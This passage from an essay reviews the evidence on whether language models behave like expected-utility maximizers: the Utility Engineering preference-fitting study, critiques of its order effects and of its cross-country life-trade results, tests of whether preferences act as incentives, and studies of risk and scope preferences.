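The best-known evidence that language models resemble utility maximizers comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

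They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. If the model has to choose between a kayak and a mug, its chance of picking the kayak should then be $\Phi(z)$, with

$$z = \frac{m_{\text{kayak}} - m_{\text{mug}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{kayak}} + v_{\text{mug}}}}$$

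The function $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to turn $z$ into a probability. If the kayak's average utility is 1, the mug's is 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the kayak 84% of the time.

A computer adjusts the numbers until they match the answers as closely as possible, and the researchers then test them on pairs it hasn't used. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the numbers to 8,965 pairs and correctly predicted its preference in 92.0% of new pairs. The same method was right 50.3% of the time for a program that answers at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (a correlation of 0.76). Circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models.

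"Coherence" here means completeness and transitivity, which are only two of the four axioms. A program that always picked the longer description would satisfy both. The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which they estimated a model's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the two prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This result is much closer to what expected utility theory requires, and it is the study's strongest support for the view that capable machines will become maximizers.

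The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The two kinds of answer are therefore connected, but neither shows what a model would do if it could act on its choice.

When models chose between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months, the more capable ones more closely followed hyperbolic discounting, the human pattern that leads Alice into the donut shop. The experiment only offered money today against money later, so it couldn't show whether a model would reverse its own plans.

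### Changing the question

GPT-4o sometimes picked "A" regardless of which option was labelled A. It did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but not when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model uses the letter to express indifference when it has to choose, which is a convincing explanation for the car example. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. This turns such cases into a 50–50 preference, and the utilities then fit much better. Some critics replied that the letter can matter more than the content, which suggests that many of the preferences are weak. Averaging also hides how the order of the options affects the model's answer when a user asks only once.

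The study's most alarming result was that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries with two sets of answer options. When GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair at least slightly, its answers produced a ranking. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so for every pair. Khan and colleagues concluded that the ranking came from how the question was asked and not from a stable preference. GPT-4o could still have a weak preference that appears only when it is forced to choose, but a model that reports no preference whenever it can seems unlikely to sacrifice ten people for one.

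Another critic reran the published code, changing only the question so that it explicitly said the people in the option not chosen would die. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. A co-author of the study replied that the original question asked about two pieces of news, so the new wording described different situations. He also said that letting models reason first brought the rates much closer to one, and agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function. This makes the result less frightening, but also makes the fitted numbers less useful for predicting what a model will do in another setting.

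*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the single utility function more directly. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise for every outcome, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule significantly, even with the prompt and the order fixed. The result doesn't quite rule out the fit in *Utility Engineering*, because that method lets some outcomes be noisier than others, and a very noisy A could also break the rule. But it does show that a model can have few circular preferences and still depart from a single ranking in other regular ways.

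A fitted utility should also affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests this by telling a model that if it succeeds at a task, an outcome it ranks as good or bad will follow. Judges who don't know which outcome was promised then compare the work. All 28 utility rankings had predicted new choices with more than 85% accuracy, but as the title indicates, the preferences did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that a test of this kind by Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect. The models may not have believed the promise, or they may already have been doing their best. Either way, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) seems right to treat such tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system and not as evidence of a stable utility function.

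### Large numbers and tiny chances

The bird survey has no close equivalent for language models, but *Utility Engineering* has some evidence on scope. The utility of saving $N$ people often followed the curve

$$U(N) = a\ln(N) + b$$

On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. That looks like scope insensitivity and conflicts with Yudkowsky's premise that each life adds the same amount, but the curve's shape may come from the method, which infers the size of a difference from how reliably a model picks the better option. If a model picks 200 lives over 100 as reliably as it picks 2,000 over 1,000, the method treats the two differences as equal, even if the model would rate the second as ten times as important when asked.

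Nobody seems to have published a test of Pascal's mugging on language models either. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) comes closest, by asking models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. The game is the endless lottery from the debate about fanaticism, with prizes in dollars instead of lives. Its expected value is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play it.

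We would learn very little from a small offer by a model, because both an expected utility maximizer and a program that repeats what people usually say could make one. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of the prize, for example, values the game at exactly 4 dollars. The study therefore changes the structure of the game to see whether a model's answers remain consistent. A test of the mugging would need similar variations, since a model could copy Yudkowsky's refusal to pay, which has been online since 2007.

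### Errors and corrections learned from people

Language models can't copy textbook answers as easily when the problems are invented. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers ChatGPT and Qwen gambles in two made-up currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In one question, a model can have 10 Tenits for certain or a coin flip between 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas. In another, the sure prize is 10 Tanas. Whatever the currencies are worth, the expected utility of the coin flip is halfway between the utilities of the two prizes, so the flip can't be worse than both. A model that strictly prefers the sure prize in both questions therefore violates expected utility theory. In another part of the study, the researchers showed the models choices made by loss-averse or gain-seeking people, then offered the models similar gambles. The study attributes the models' biases to mimicry without understanding.

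Payne also traces the biases to language, which he thinks carries human habits of judging risk. *Utility Engineering* finds that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and tentatively attributes this to overlapping training data. Yudkowsky expected machines to escape some of our biases because they need not face the pressures that produced them, but a model trained on our writing can pick up those biases anyway.

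The improvement with reasoning fits the prediction better, and Omohundro might say he expected it. But the improvement, like the preference for a sure gain, has a source in human writing. The training text includes textbooks that explain how to calculate an expected value, and a model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to use them.
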